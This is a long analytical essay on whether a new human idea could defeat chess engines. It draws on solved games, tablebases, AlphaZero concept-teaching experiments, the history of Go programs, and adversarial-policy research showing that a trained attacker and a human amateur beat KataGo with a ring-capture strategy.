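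Chow's standard is lower, since a draw is enough to equal the best human efforts. The simplest way to test it would be to enter an engine in a world championship final and play its first choice on every move. Correspondence players call someone who merely forwards an engine's moves a postman, and Nickel's six-engine match was partly about how far a postman could get in official tournaments. Nickel regretted making this question so central because people disagreed about what a postman was allowed to do. With fixed rules, entering a postman would be a very good test, and a harder one than Chow's standard requires, because the engine would face people who had engines too. A postman would have failed in Hradecky's semi-final. Hradecky once offered a bishop that every engine he tried recommended taking, and taking it would have lost.

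Edwards credits neural networks with the change since then. If he is right, machines may have needed a new idea to match people who had days for each move, although they had not needed one to beat the champion at tournament speed. But most of the decisive games had disappeared before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. The winner of the 24th final, which began in 2009, still won six of 16 games. By the time the 29th ended in 2018, nine games in ten were draws. So engines with hand-written evaluation functions had already made the players who used them very hard to beat, though this does not show that those engines could have competed without the players' help.

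## Whether an undiscovered chess idea could defeat the engines

Correspondence finalists almost never beat one another, but they all consult much the same engines. If those engines shared a blind spot, the finalists would probably have it too, and their draws would not reveal it. Friedman's decisive idea would have to exploit such a blind spot.

### How the idea would have to work

The theory Friedman imagined in 2004 only had to be right about certain kinds of positions, perhaps against the engines' advice. It would then expand to explain how a player can steer a game towards those positions. He compared tournament games to timed debates and thought correspondence games were probably a better test of ideas, although there are fewer of them.

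Nothing in the design of chess engines rules out defeat by an undiscovered idea. An engine's score for a position is an estimate that its developers fitted to positions from earlier games. If engines underrate a kind of position, they avoid it, so few examples of it enter the data and the mistake can persist. Search corrects the mistake only when its consequences appear within the search depth, and an advantage may take forty moves to become visible.

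AlphaZero's win over Stockfish 8 is a precedent. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, so it must have evaluated them far better. For some years the best engine had been misjudging positions in ways that nobody could demonstrate until AlphaZero appeared. For Friedman to be right, a human would have to expose such errors again.

### Mobility in Othello

Chow based his reply on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc turns over any line of enemy discs between it and another of the player's own, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Beginners soon learn to take the corners, but they are slower to understand mobility, which means having many moves to choose from while leaving the opponent few. Chow said a moderately good player who understands mobility usually needs only five or six moves to reach a totally winning position against someone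 who does not.

Othello therefore contained several decisive ideas in Friedman's sense. Chow asked whether players could expect to find more, and he thought they could not. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0. By 2004, Chow reported, people had improved by learning from the programs, but the programs were so much stronger that nobody bothered to hold matches between them any more. According to *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper on a self-taught Othello program, the strongest programs play the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly by following every line to the end.

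These programs showed that close games between good players are decided in the endgame, where each side has little room for error and the correct move often has no intelligible reason behind it except that it works. Chow thought it extremely unlikely that any concept could overcome this difficulty. He had asked the mathematician David Wolfe to look into one known concept, parity, which is about getting the last move in each empty region of the board and resembles ideas from the mathematical theory of games, but tactical complications made progress difficult.

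Chow's argument has a gap, because a concept can decide a game long before it reaches an inscrutable endgame. Mobility does so within half a dozen moves. Such endgames show that no simple concept describes perfect play, but Friedman only needs one that improves on the engines' judgement earlier in the game. Chow's better evidence is that Othello programs with only a few concepts became unbeatable for people who knew every concept anyone had found.

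### Working backwards from mate

Chow believed that chess was following the path of Othello, and his evidence was the endgame tablebases. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson explained how a tablebase for White's king and queen against Black's king and rook was constructed (Friedel, 2018, *How God plays chess*).

1. The program lists every legal position with these pieces, about 1.9 million in all.
2. It marks with a 0 each position in which Black is already checkmated.
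3. It takes back one white move from each of these positions and marks the results with a 1. In them, White can mate at once.
4. It looks for positions in which every legal black move leads to a position marked 1, and marks them with a 2.
5. It continues in the same way, alternating between the two sides, until it finds no new positions to mark.

The steps for the two sides differ because White needs only one winning move, while Black is lost only if every move loses. Thompson's program finished in half a day on a Bell Labs mainframe. It gave a number to more than 1.7 million positions. The highest was 61 plies, so the longest win takes 31 moves. The rest are draws, except for a few in which White loses the queen and then the game.

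Grandmasters repeatedly failed to win this ending against Thompson's table, though they had considered it easy. Walter Browne, a former US champion, could not win within fifty moves from one of the two hardest positions. Karpov and Kasparov also failed, in a hurried attempt in a press room. Peter Leko, then 14 and later a leading grandmaster, failed one evening at Friedel's house. Overnight he worked out a method in his head, and he then won flawlessly.

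Leko's success supports Friedman on one point. An ending with four pieces contained a method that a person could learn overnight and that some of the world's best players did not know. But the method gave Leko no advantage over the table, which already played the ending perfectly.

By 2018 programmers had calculated all the endings with up to seven pieces, about 500 trillion positions. They cannot use the same method for all 32 pieces. Thompson told Friedel that just storing the result would require dismantling a planetary system.

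### Wins that nobody can explain

*Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) describes a position that could have arisen in the 2010 world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White has a king, two rooks and a pawn against Black's king and queen. White can force mate in 99 moves, but the only winning first move is to play the king from f2 to g2. This move does not give check or advance the pawn, which White needs to promote.

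With best play, the two sides later reach a position in which mate is 56 moves away. A white rook gives check twice and returns to its square, which leaves the same position but with Black to move. Players know this device from simpler endings, where it puts the opponent in zugzwang. Regan has no idea why it is necessary here. In another ending, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture.

Regan would also like to find concepts that each cover many positions, all won or all drawn, so that a program would have to store relatively few exceptions. A useful concept would have to be quick to apply as well as short. The rules of chess are already a very short description of every table, because they determine all its entries, but as far as anyone knows, working out even one hard entry from them takes nearly as much computing as building the whole table.

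Chow claimed in 2007 that play is typically inscrutable in endings where one side has slightly more material. With two rooks against a rook and a knight, for example, many positions can be won only by playing perfectly for several hundred moves, and almost any mistake by the stronger side leads to a draw. Shipman replied the next day that Chow was essentially right, but that these endings were less chaotic than Chow had described.

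He thought a grandmaster could learn to play every five-piece ending nearly perfectly except queen and pawn against queen. Traditional theory had also been partly right. Players already knew that a queen beats a bishop and a knight unless the two pieces reach a particular fortress, which analysts had found in the nineteenth century or earlier. But they wrongly expected two bishops to draw against a queen, and they underestimated how often two knights can draw.

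Shipman's other correction was that some very long wins are hard to spoil. A rook and bishop can take hundreds of moves to beat two knights, but nearly every position with these pieces is a win for the stronger side. People fail to win this endgame because they cannot make progress.

This distinction helps Friedman's case. Where only one move is correct at each turn, a concept would have to identify that move every time. In an ending that is generally won, a rough sense of direction might be enough, and an engine without a table might lack it because its search shows no progress. Slow wins of this kind could exist in positions with twenty pieces, far more than any table covers. The fifty-move rule would turn the longest of them into draws, unless the winning plan included an occasional pawn move.

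In 2004 Chow had also said that he could not think of a practical game resembling the solved endings, in which both sides manoeuvre inexplicably for dozens of moves until one of them is lost. He thought grandmasters usually won for mundane reasons, such as better preparation or fewer miscalculations. Friedman answered that he had seen great players call each other's manoeuvres inexplicable. If Chow was right about practical games, the tablebases are less relevant than he supposed, because they cover positions that seldom arise in games.

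He partly admitted this in 2007. He wrote that the starting position may be so "dead drawn" that the knife edges never matter, meaning that there are many ways to draw. Othello is more delicate, because a supposed draw can turn out to be a loss by 31 discs to 33. He therefore conceded that checkers might be a better analogy for chess than Othello. This weakens his argument from chaos, but it is a bigger problem for Friedman, because an engine can misjudge a great deal without losing if there are many ways to draw.

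### What the solved games add

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers later in 2007. They showed that the game is a draw and produced a strategy that secures the draw from the starting position. No new idea about checkers can beat a program that follows this strategy.

The same may now be true of Othello. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced that perfect play leads to a draw, as human experts had predicted. He started with the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting symmetrical ones as one, and had the program Edax estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 of them that would together prove the draw if the estimates were correct. To check those estimates, Edax had to establish results for about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Alpha-beta and a good choice of what to prove let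 it skip nearly all of Othello's roughly 10^28 positions.

Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted in November that nobody had yet independently verified or refereed the proof. Takizawa thought it very unlikely that a hardware error could change the result. His program never loses, but he does not guarantee that it will punish an opponent's blunder.

Such a proof is harder for chess than for Othello because chess positions can recur. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a later paper on 6-by-6 Othello, points out that a position can never recur in Othello. Every move fills a square, so a program that searches far enough always reaches the end of the game. Chess players can move their pieces back and forth, so even a deep search may not reach a result. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but adds that this might require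 theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

Gardner's minichess, a closer relative of chess that uses the ordinary pieces on a 5 by 5 board, is also a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports a proof produced with an adapted version of Stockfish, run mostly on ordinary laptops. The game is about as difficult as checkers by the usual measures, yet a person can check the whole proof. The analysis also found positions that Stockfish evaluated wrongly, so an engine can misjudge positions even in a game that no opponent can win by force.

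None of this proves that ordinary chess is a draw. Small changes to a game can alter its result, as with Othello, which is a win for the second player on a 6-by-6 board. But the belief that chess is a draw has held up through decades of increasingly strong play, and the prospects of a decisive idea depend almost entirely on whether it is true.

### The draw ceiling

Suppose that the starting position is a draw, and let p be the share of games in which an engine makes a losing mistake against a certain opponent. If the opponent exploits every such mistake and never loses, all the other games are draws. The opponent's score is then

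p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

and no idea can raise it any further without making the engine go wrong more often.

| Share of games in which the engine makes a losing mistake | Highest possible score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 51.5% | 10 |
| 15.5% | 57.8% | 54 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 90% | 382 |

AlphaZero's long match with Stockfish 8 corresponds to the second row. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six, so it scored almost as much as anyone could have from that number of mistakes by Stockfish. Its judgement was better than Stockfish's and largely unlike it, yet it still drew 84% of the games. If crushing engines means taking three quarters of the points, a player with Friedman's idea would have to beat them in at least half the games.

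Friedman could reply that p depends on the opponent. Engines rarely lose to each other from balanced positions, but that shows only that other engines seldom set them problems they cannot solve, and a player with a new idea would set different ones. That is true, so high draw rates cannot refute the conjecture. But the new problems would have to be unusual, because the player would have to reach them from a level opening, against an opponent that avoids immediate tactical mistakes and usually has several adequate moves.

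Perfect play would not be enough to defeat the engines. Thompson found that when his program reached a drawn position, it did not try to win and might give up its queen for a rook, since the result stayed the same. A table of results does not show which drawn positions are difficult for an opponent. Friedman's theory would have to identify the ones that are difficult for engines, including engines that their developers had improved after the first defeats.

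Engine tests show that draws strongly limit how often the stronger engine can win. A reader of Friedel's article reported a test in which Kai Laskos had Stockfish play a copy of itself that was deliberately handicapped with a transposition table of an unsuitable size. The properly configured version won 189 games, lost 66 and drew 745. Engine events use unbalanced openings because the stronger engine's advantage shows regularly only in positions near the border between a draw and a win.

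Such events would be a good place to test a theory like Friedman's. Someone who understood an unbalanced opening better than the engines might win with the favoured side and draw with the other. But an opponent free to choose the opening could avoid it.

Friedel expects the ceiling to be permanent. He predicts that no program will ever reach a rating of 4000, because one rated 3900 could always hold the draw, though these numbers are guesses. He also reports Thompson's view that most legal positions are probably drawn, which is doubtful. One reader objected that pieces placed at random usually leave one side far ahead, and about nine in ten positions in Thompson's table are wins for the side with the queen. But the argument depends only on positions that arise when both sides play well.

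The ceiling does not rule out the first of Friedman's three forms from 2010, about a player who consistently beats other humans. People make losing mistakes often enough for a much better player to win most games against them. An idea could therefore transform human chess and still bring almost no wins against engines.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess engines may already contain ideas that are new to people. AlphaZero learned without human games, but Tom McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network represents many human concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the results.

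When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers turns the position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v. The more of the concept a position contains, the higher the weighted sum v · z. To find useful weights without knowing what they would mean, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with clearly worse lines. They then looked for the smallest weights that satisfied

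v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes makes many of them zero, which helps to isolate a single concept. If a plan serves to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed, because these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the final version's move in less than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Requiring agreement this low eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

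To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared the numbers the network computed for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In the last layer of the main part of the network, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

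The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but not quite that people don't know it. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it against human opponents, and the concepts came from AlphaZero's games in the first place.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts with four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

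| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula, applied to their counts, gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still larger than chance would normally produce, but much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

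It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The pupil networks had a comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had none. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles illustrates the ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5, let a black pawn drive it away, and only then put it on e3. The detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its first four puzzles and two of the next four.

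Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing material for a lasting advantage are both old ideas. The grandmasters were surprised to see them combined in positions where a player following human principles would do something else. Even Schut and colleagues have trouble explaining what the puzzles for a concept have in common. If AlphaZero is better than people because of many small pieces of knowledge like this combination, there may be no single decisive idea to extract.

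The experiment counts against the most pessimistic version of Chow's argument. Some moves that look inexplicable to a grandmaster can be learned from a handful of examples, so not all such moves are isolated accidents. But the method can extract only what an engine already represents, and beating the engines requires an idea they do not have. The method might therefore help a person beat other people, but not the engines.

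### Blocked positions and fortresses

Players who wanted to exploit what engines lack have usually blocked the position with interlocking pawns or built a fortress. The fortress is a good example of a concept that can replace calculation. In one drawn position with a rook against a queen, known for more than two hundred years, the rook keeps checking the white king from a safe distance. If the king goes one way, the rook pins and wins the queen, and if it goes the other, Black forces stalemate. A player who understands this knows the game is drawn however long it continues. A search without an endgame table may find only that White still has a queen against a rook.

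People have used this weakness with some success. Nickel held Hydra to a draw with a fortress in 2005, and Naroditsky did the same to Stockfish in 2014 by closing the position. But a fortress only saves half a point for the side that would otherwise lose. To win, the human must also have a slow plan that the engine misses, or the engine must ruin its own position by avoiding a draw.

Deep pawn endings used to give humans another chance against engines. In the last game of the 2010 championship match, Anand calculated eleven moves ahead that he would win an ending with a king and three pawns on each side. Many spectators' programs, after running for minutes, rated his move a blunder that allowed a draw. Since Anand found the win by calculating, a program could find it by searching further, and engines have since become much better at that.

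Engines have played so few serious games against people since 2006 that it is hard to say how well anti-computer play would work today. Correspondence chess players have time to prepare a blocked position and an engine to guard against tactical mistakes, yet they very rarely win. In Go, however, researchers have found a strategy that beats programs far stronger than any human. A chess engine may still draw after completely misevaluating a position, but Go games almost never end in draws, so a similar error can lose the program the game.

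## Go, where programmers needed new ideas and a new idea beat the machines

Chow advised anyone who still sided with Friedman in 2007 to give up on chess and argue that Go is AI-complete. The best Go programs were "hopelessly bad", and the techniques that had worked in chess did not seem to help. He also thought a decisive idea was much more plausible in Go, because its theory was still rudimentary. He did not trust top players who claimed to know fairly well how many points Black should win by with perfect play. Even so, he did not believe that Go was AI-complete.

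In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move. A connected group stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it, and the opponent captures the group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

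### Why chess methods failed

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. With perfect move ordering, each extra ply of alpha-beta search multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess. The 40 billion positions that Deep Blue examined per move would cover 12 plies in chess and 8 in Go. That is a serious loss of depth, but Belle became a chess master with searches of about eight plies, so the number of moves cannot fully explain why Go was harder for computers.

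The lack of a workable evaluation function was a bigger obstacle. A chess program can get a useful estimate of who is ahead just by counting material. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive. Twenty stones may be doomed while three others are safe, and often only a long sequence of moves settles which groups live. In a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn, one player repeatedly threatens a capture and the other escapes each time by a single move, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. One stone in the far corner can reverse the outcome, but the ladder may last dozens of moves, and an eight-ply search stops long before the end.

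Strong players judge such positions with concepts such as good shape, life and death, and sente, the initiative a player keeps by making moves the opponent must answer. In 2004 Chow observed that people understood these concepts too poorly to program them, and that a moderately strong amateur could easily beat the best program. He suggested having professionals judge positions, since they were much stronger than the machines. He expected that clarifying their concepts would lead to much stronger programs, but the improvement came from other methods.

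### Replacing judgement with random games

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. The method was about a year old when Chow called Go programs hopeless. To evaluate a position, the program plays the game to the end with mostly random moves and records who wins. This is practical in Go because the board fills up and the program can easily score the final position. One random game reveals almost nothing, but thousands show which side has the better chances. Others had tried random games in Go since the early 1990s. Coulom's advance was to combine them with a search tree that grows towards the better moves.

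AlphaZero's search is a later version of this method that evaluates new positions with a neural network instead of random games. Each iteration of the original method has four steps.

1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves already in its tree, choosing among them with a formula that balances success against neglect.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new position.
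3. It finishes the game from there with quick, mostly random moves.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through.

The standard formula, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, selects the move with the highest value of

w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is how many of them the player to move won, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has run 100 simulations.

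| Move | Simulations | Wins | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 33 | 0.69 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0.84 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 0.60 |

The program tries B in the next simulation, although A has won more often, because ten games are too few to judge B. If B then lost three random games in a row, the program would return to A.

Progress was quick at first. In Go, the weaker player can receive extra stones at the start as a handicap. MoGo, another program of this kind, beat a professional in 2008 with a nine-stone handicap, and Crazy Stone beat one in 2013 with four. Four stones is still a large advantage between strong players, so programs using the new search were still weaker than professionals.

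### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and it correctly predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game because the network otherwise tended to memorise whole games. AlphaGo used the policy network to focus the search on promising moves, and it evaluated positions by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a fast simulated game.

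In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, as *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016) reported. The final score was 4–1. An equally strong program would have won at least four games out of five about 19 per cent of the time, so the match alone did not prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee. Its 3–0 win in 2017 over Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, left little doubt.

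There is a strong case that Monte Carlo tree search was a programming breakthrough. Random simulation was decades old, but using it to grow a game tree was new, and it worked where decades of hand-written evaluation had failed. The case for the value network is weaker if a breakthrough must be a new concept, since programs had learned to evaluate backgammon positions from self-play in the early 1990s. But the value network gave Go programmers a good evaluation function, which they had never managed to write.

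Nobody has proved that these ideas were necessary. In October 2007 Hsu predicted that a machine using essentially Deep Blue's methods would reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. He was right about the date, but the successful machine used other methods, so his claim about alpha-beta remains untested. Still, Go programmers had alpha-beta and the same improving computers as chess programmers, and by 1997 only the chess programmers had built a machine that beat the world champion.

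The contrast with Go suggests why chess did not need a comparable idea. Shannon could list the main features of a chess position in an appendix, and a search of modest depth corrected many of the mistakes that came from evaluating positions with such a list. Chow's claim that chess needed no significant new ideas was substantial, since the same claim would have been false of Go.

He was also right that Go is not AI-complete, at least on the every-method reading. AlphaGo's methods carried over to other problems better than Deep Blue's did, since AlphaZero used a version of them to learn chess and shogi as well. But building AlphaGo did not teach its builders how to make a program that could write novels.

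### The ring that beats KataGo

By the early 2020s Go programs were far stronger than any human. The strongest one available to the public was KataGo, released by the programmer David Wu in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns mostly from self-play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, as they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

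This adversary started from random play and faced frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then later ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its inner workings.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, so that the game ended under scoring rules that counted some hopeless stones as alive. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) objected that KataGo would have won these games under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

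The second adversary wins by capturing stones, so the objection does not apply. It begins with poor moves near the edge and makes a small group that looks dead (unable to avoid capture). KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, then captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo rated its winning chances above 90 per cent before the tenth move. Just before move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

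KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it looks at before a move. A few hundred visits are more than enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits, and training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

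KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wu suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring without changing who was winning. Parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions in each pair. This shows that the ring affects the network's calculations, but not that the network miscounts liberties.

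More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that train against deeper search learn to set deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

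### An amateur repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Between ordinary opponents, that score would indicate a rating lead of more than 450 points.

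He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically any human or machine. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people later beat several more leading programs in the same way. Several programs therefore shared the flaw, and exploiting it did not require a sequence of moves too precise for a person to remember.

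The adversary is otherwise a very poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and practically any experienced player beats the adversary. A single rating scale cannot represent this circle because it must rank one of the three highest.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

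From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that this design might cause the flaw.

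| Defence | Program attacked | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Specially trained KataGo | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers captured rings, but the attacks had become harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27 per cent of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another attack on the program with nine rounds of training won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

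The transformer also lost, so the flaw does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters a ring built on purpose, and if one appears, both sides evaluate it wrongly in the same way. Self-play would explain why so many different programs share the flaw, but the experiments do not establish that it is the cause.

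*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two types. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But nobody trained a new attacker against this network in the experiment. Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, but that the defence fails when the attacker can adapt.

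These tests included no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so they do not show how vulnerable the program is in 2026. Researchers are still studying the general problem. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp, because a program can win most of its games and still play imperfectly.

### How close this comes to Friedman's idea

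The ring strategy fits part of what Friedman described in 2004. It identifies positions as good for one side when the computer judges otherwise, and that side keeps winning. People can understand and use it without deep calculation, yet it went unnoticed for years while strong players studied with these programs every day. This is some evidence against the view that such an idea would already have been found.

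It differs from his decisive idea because it relies on an opponent who misjudges rings of stones, and human players do not. Of the three forms he gave in 2010, Pelrine's wins satisfy only the one about beating computers, because the strategy does not beat competent humans, and a person playing with KataGo's help could notice the danger and overrule the program.

Friedman expected a human thinker to have the insight, but here a program found it by playing an enormous number of games against the engine it beat, and people learned it from the program. A person could still make such a discovery in chess, but this result suggests that a targeted search by machine is a more promising way to find an engine's weaknesses than general reflection on the game.

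### Whether chess engines have a similar flaw

The evidence for chess is much weaker. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether chess engines give the same value to pairs of positions that must have the same value. Without pawns or castling, for example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value. They had Leela evaluate 200,000 such positions before and after rotating or mirroring them. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases, although it had searched 400 positions each time. They found similar errors in Stockfish.

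When the two sides were exchanged in ordinary positions, changes that large occurred only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Searching eight times as much cut the number of errors by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed mate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 per cent to zero after the move was made.

These are errors in single positions, and Fluri and colleagues did not show how an opponent could cause them. The ring strategy is dangerous because the attacker can build a ring in almost any game. A chess player would need an equally reliable way to make the engine err.

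Deep alpha-beta search probably makes such a route harder to find. In a sample of the adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary captured the ring on average about eight plies after the last move that could have saved it. With perfect move ordering, a full eight-ply search requires examining about 3 million final positions in chess, which Stockfish could do in a twentieth of a second at its 2018 speed. In Go it requires examining nearly 8 billion. KataGo must therefore rely on its network to choose which moves to examine, and if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it.

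A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* similarly sees some of the later attacks as attempts to delay the collapse beyond what the network can foresee. If that is right, these attacks are related to the horizon effect, and greater depth is a natural defence.

Alpha-beta does not protect against a mistake that persists throughout the search, as blocked positions and fortresses show. Leela may also be more vulnerable than Stockfish, because it uses the same kind of search as KataGo and, like KataGo, was trained by self-play. But a chess trap would have to stay hidden for much longer than eight plies to catch Stockfish regularly.

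### Chow's conjecture and the missing ladder

Arimaa is a good test of Chow's conjecture that no humanly playable two-player strategy game is AI-complete. Its inventor, Omar Syed, designed it in the early 2000s to be easy for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess set, and a player takes up to four steps per turn, which allows around 17,000 possible turns. Syed offered a prize for a program that could beat strong human players on ordinary hardware. Wu, who later created KataGo, won it in 2015 with a program called Sharp, which won seven of nine games against three players.

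Sharp used alpha-beta search with a largely hand-written evaluation and had learned from past games which moves to try first. Refined chess methods were therefore enough to win at Arimaa a year before Lee Sedol lost at Go, even though Arimaa offers far more choices per turn than Go. Arimaa's pieces differ in strength, so a program can estimate who is ahead by counting them. This supports the view that Go was so difficult more because its positions are hard to evaluate than because it has so many moves. But Arimaa had far fewer experienced players than chess or Go, so the standard of human play was probably lower.

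Poker and Stratego extend the test to games with hidden information. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays itself, works out how much better each alternative move would have done, and chooses the better moves more often. In suitable games, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that related methods might remedy KataGo's weakness. One of these methods produced DeepNash, which in 2022 ranked among the best players on a leading Stratego website. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's.

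In each case a specialised program reached a very high level, and its methods did not yield general intelligence. These cases are good support for the conjecture, but examples cannot prove a claim about every possible game. The conjecture is also limited to "strategy games", which excludes the most likely exceptions. Turing's imitation game, for example, is easy to follow but has no formal rules for what counts as a good move.

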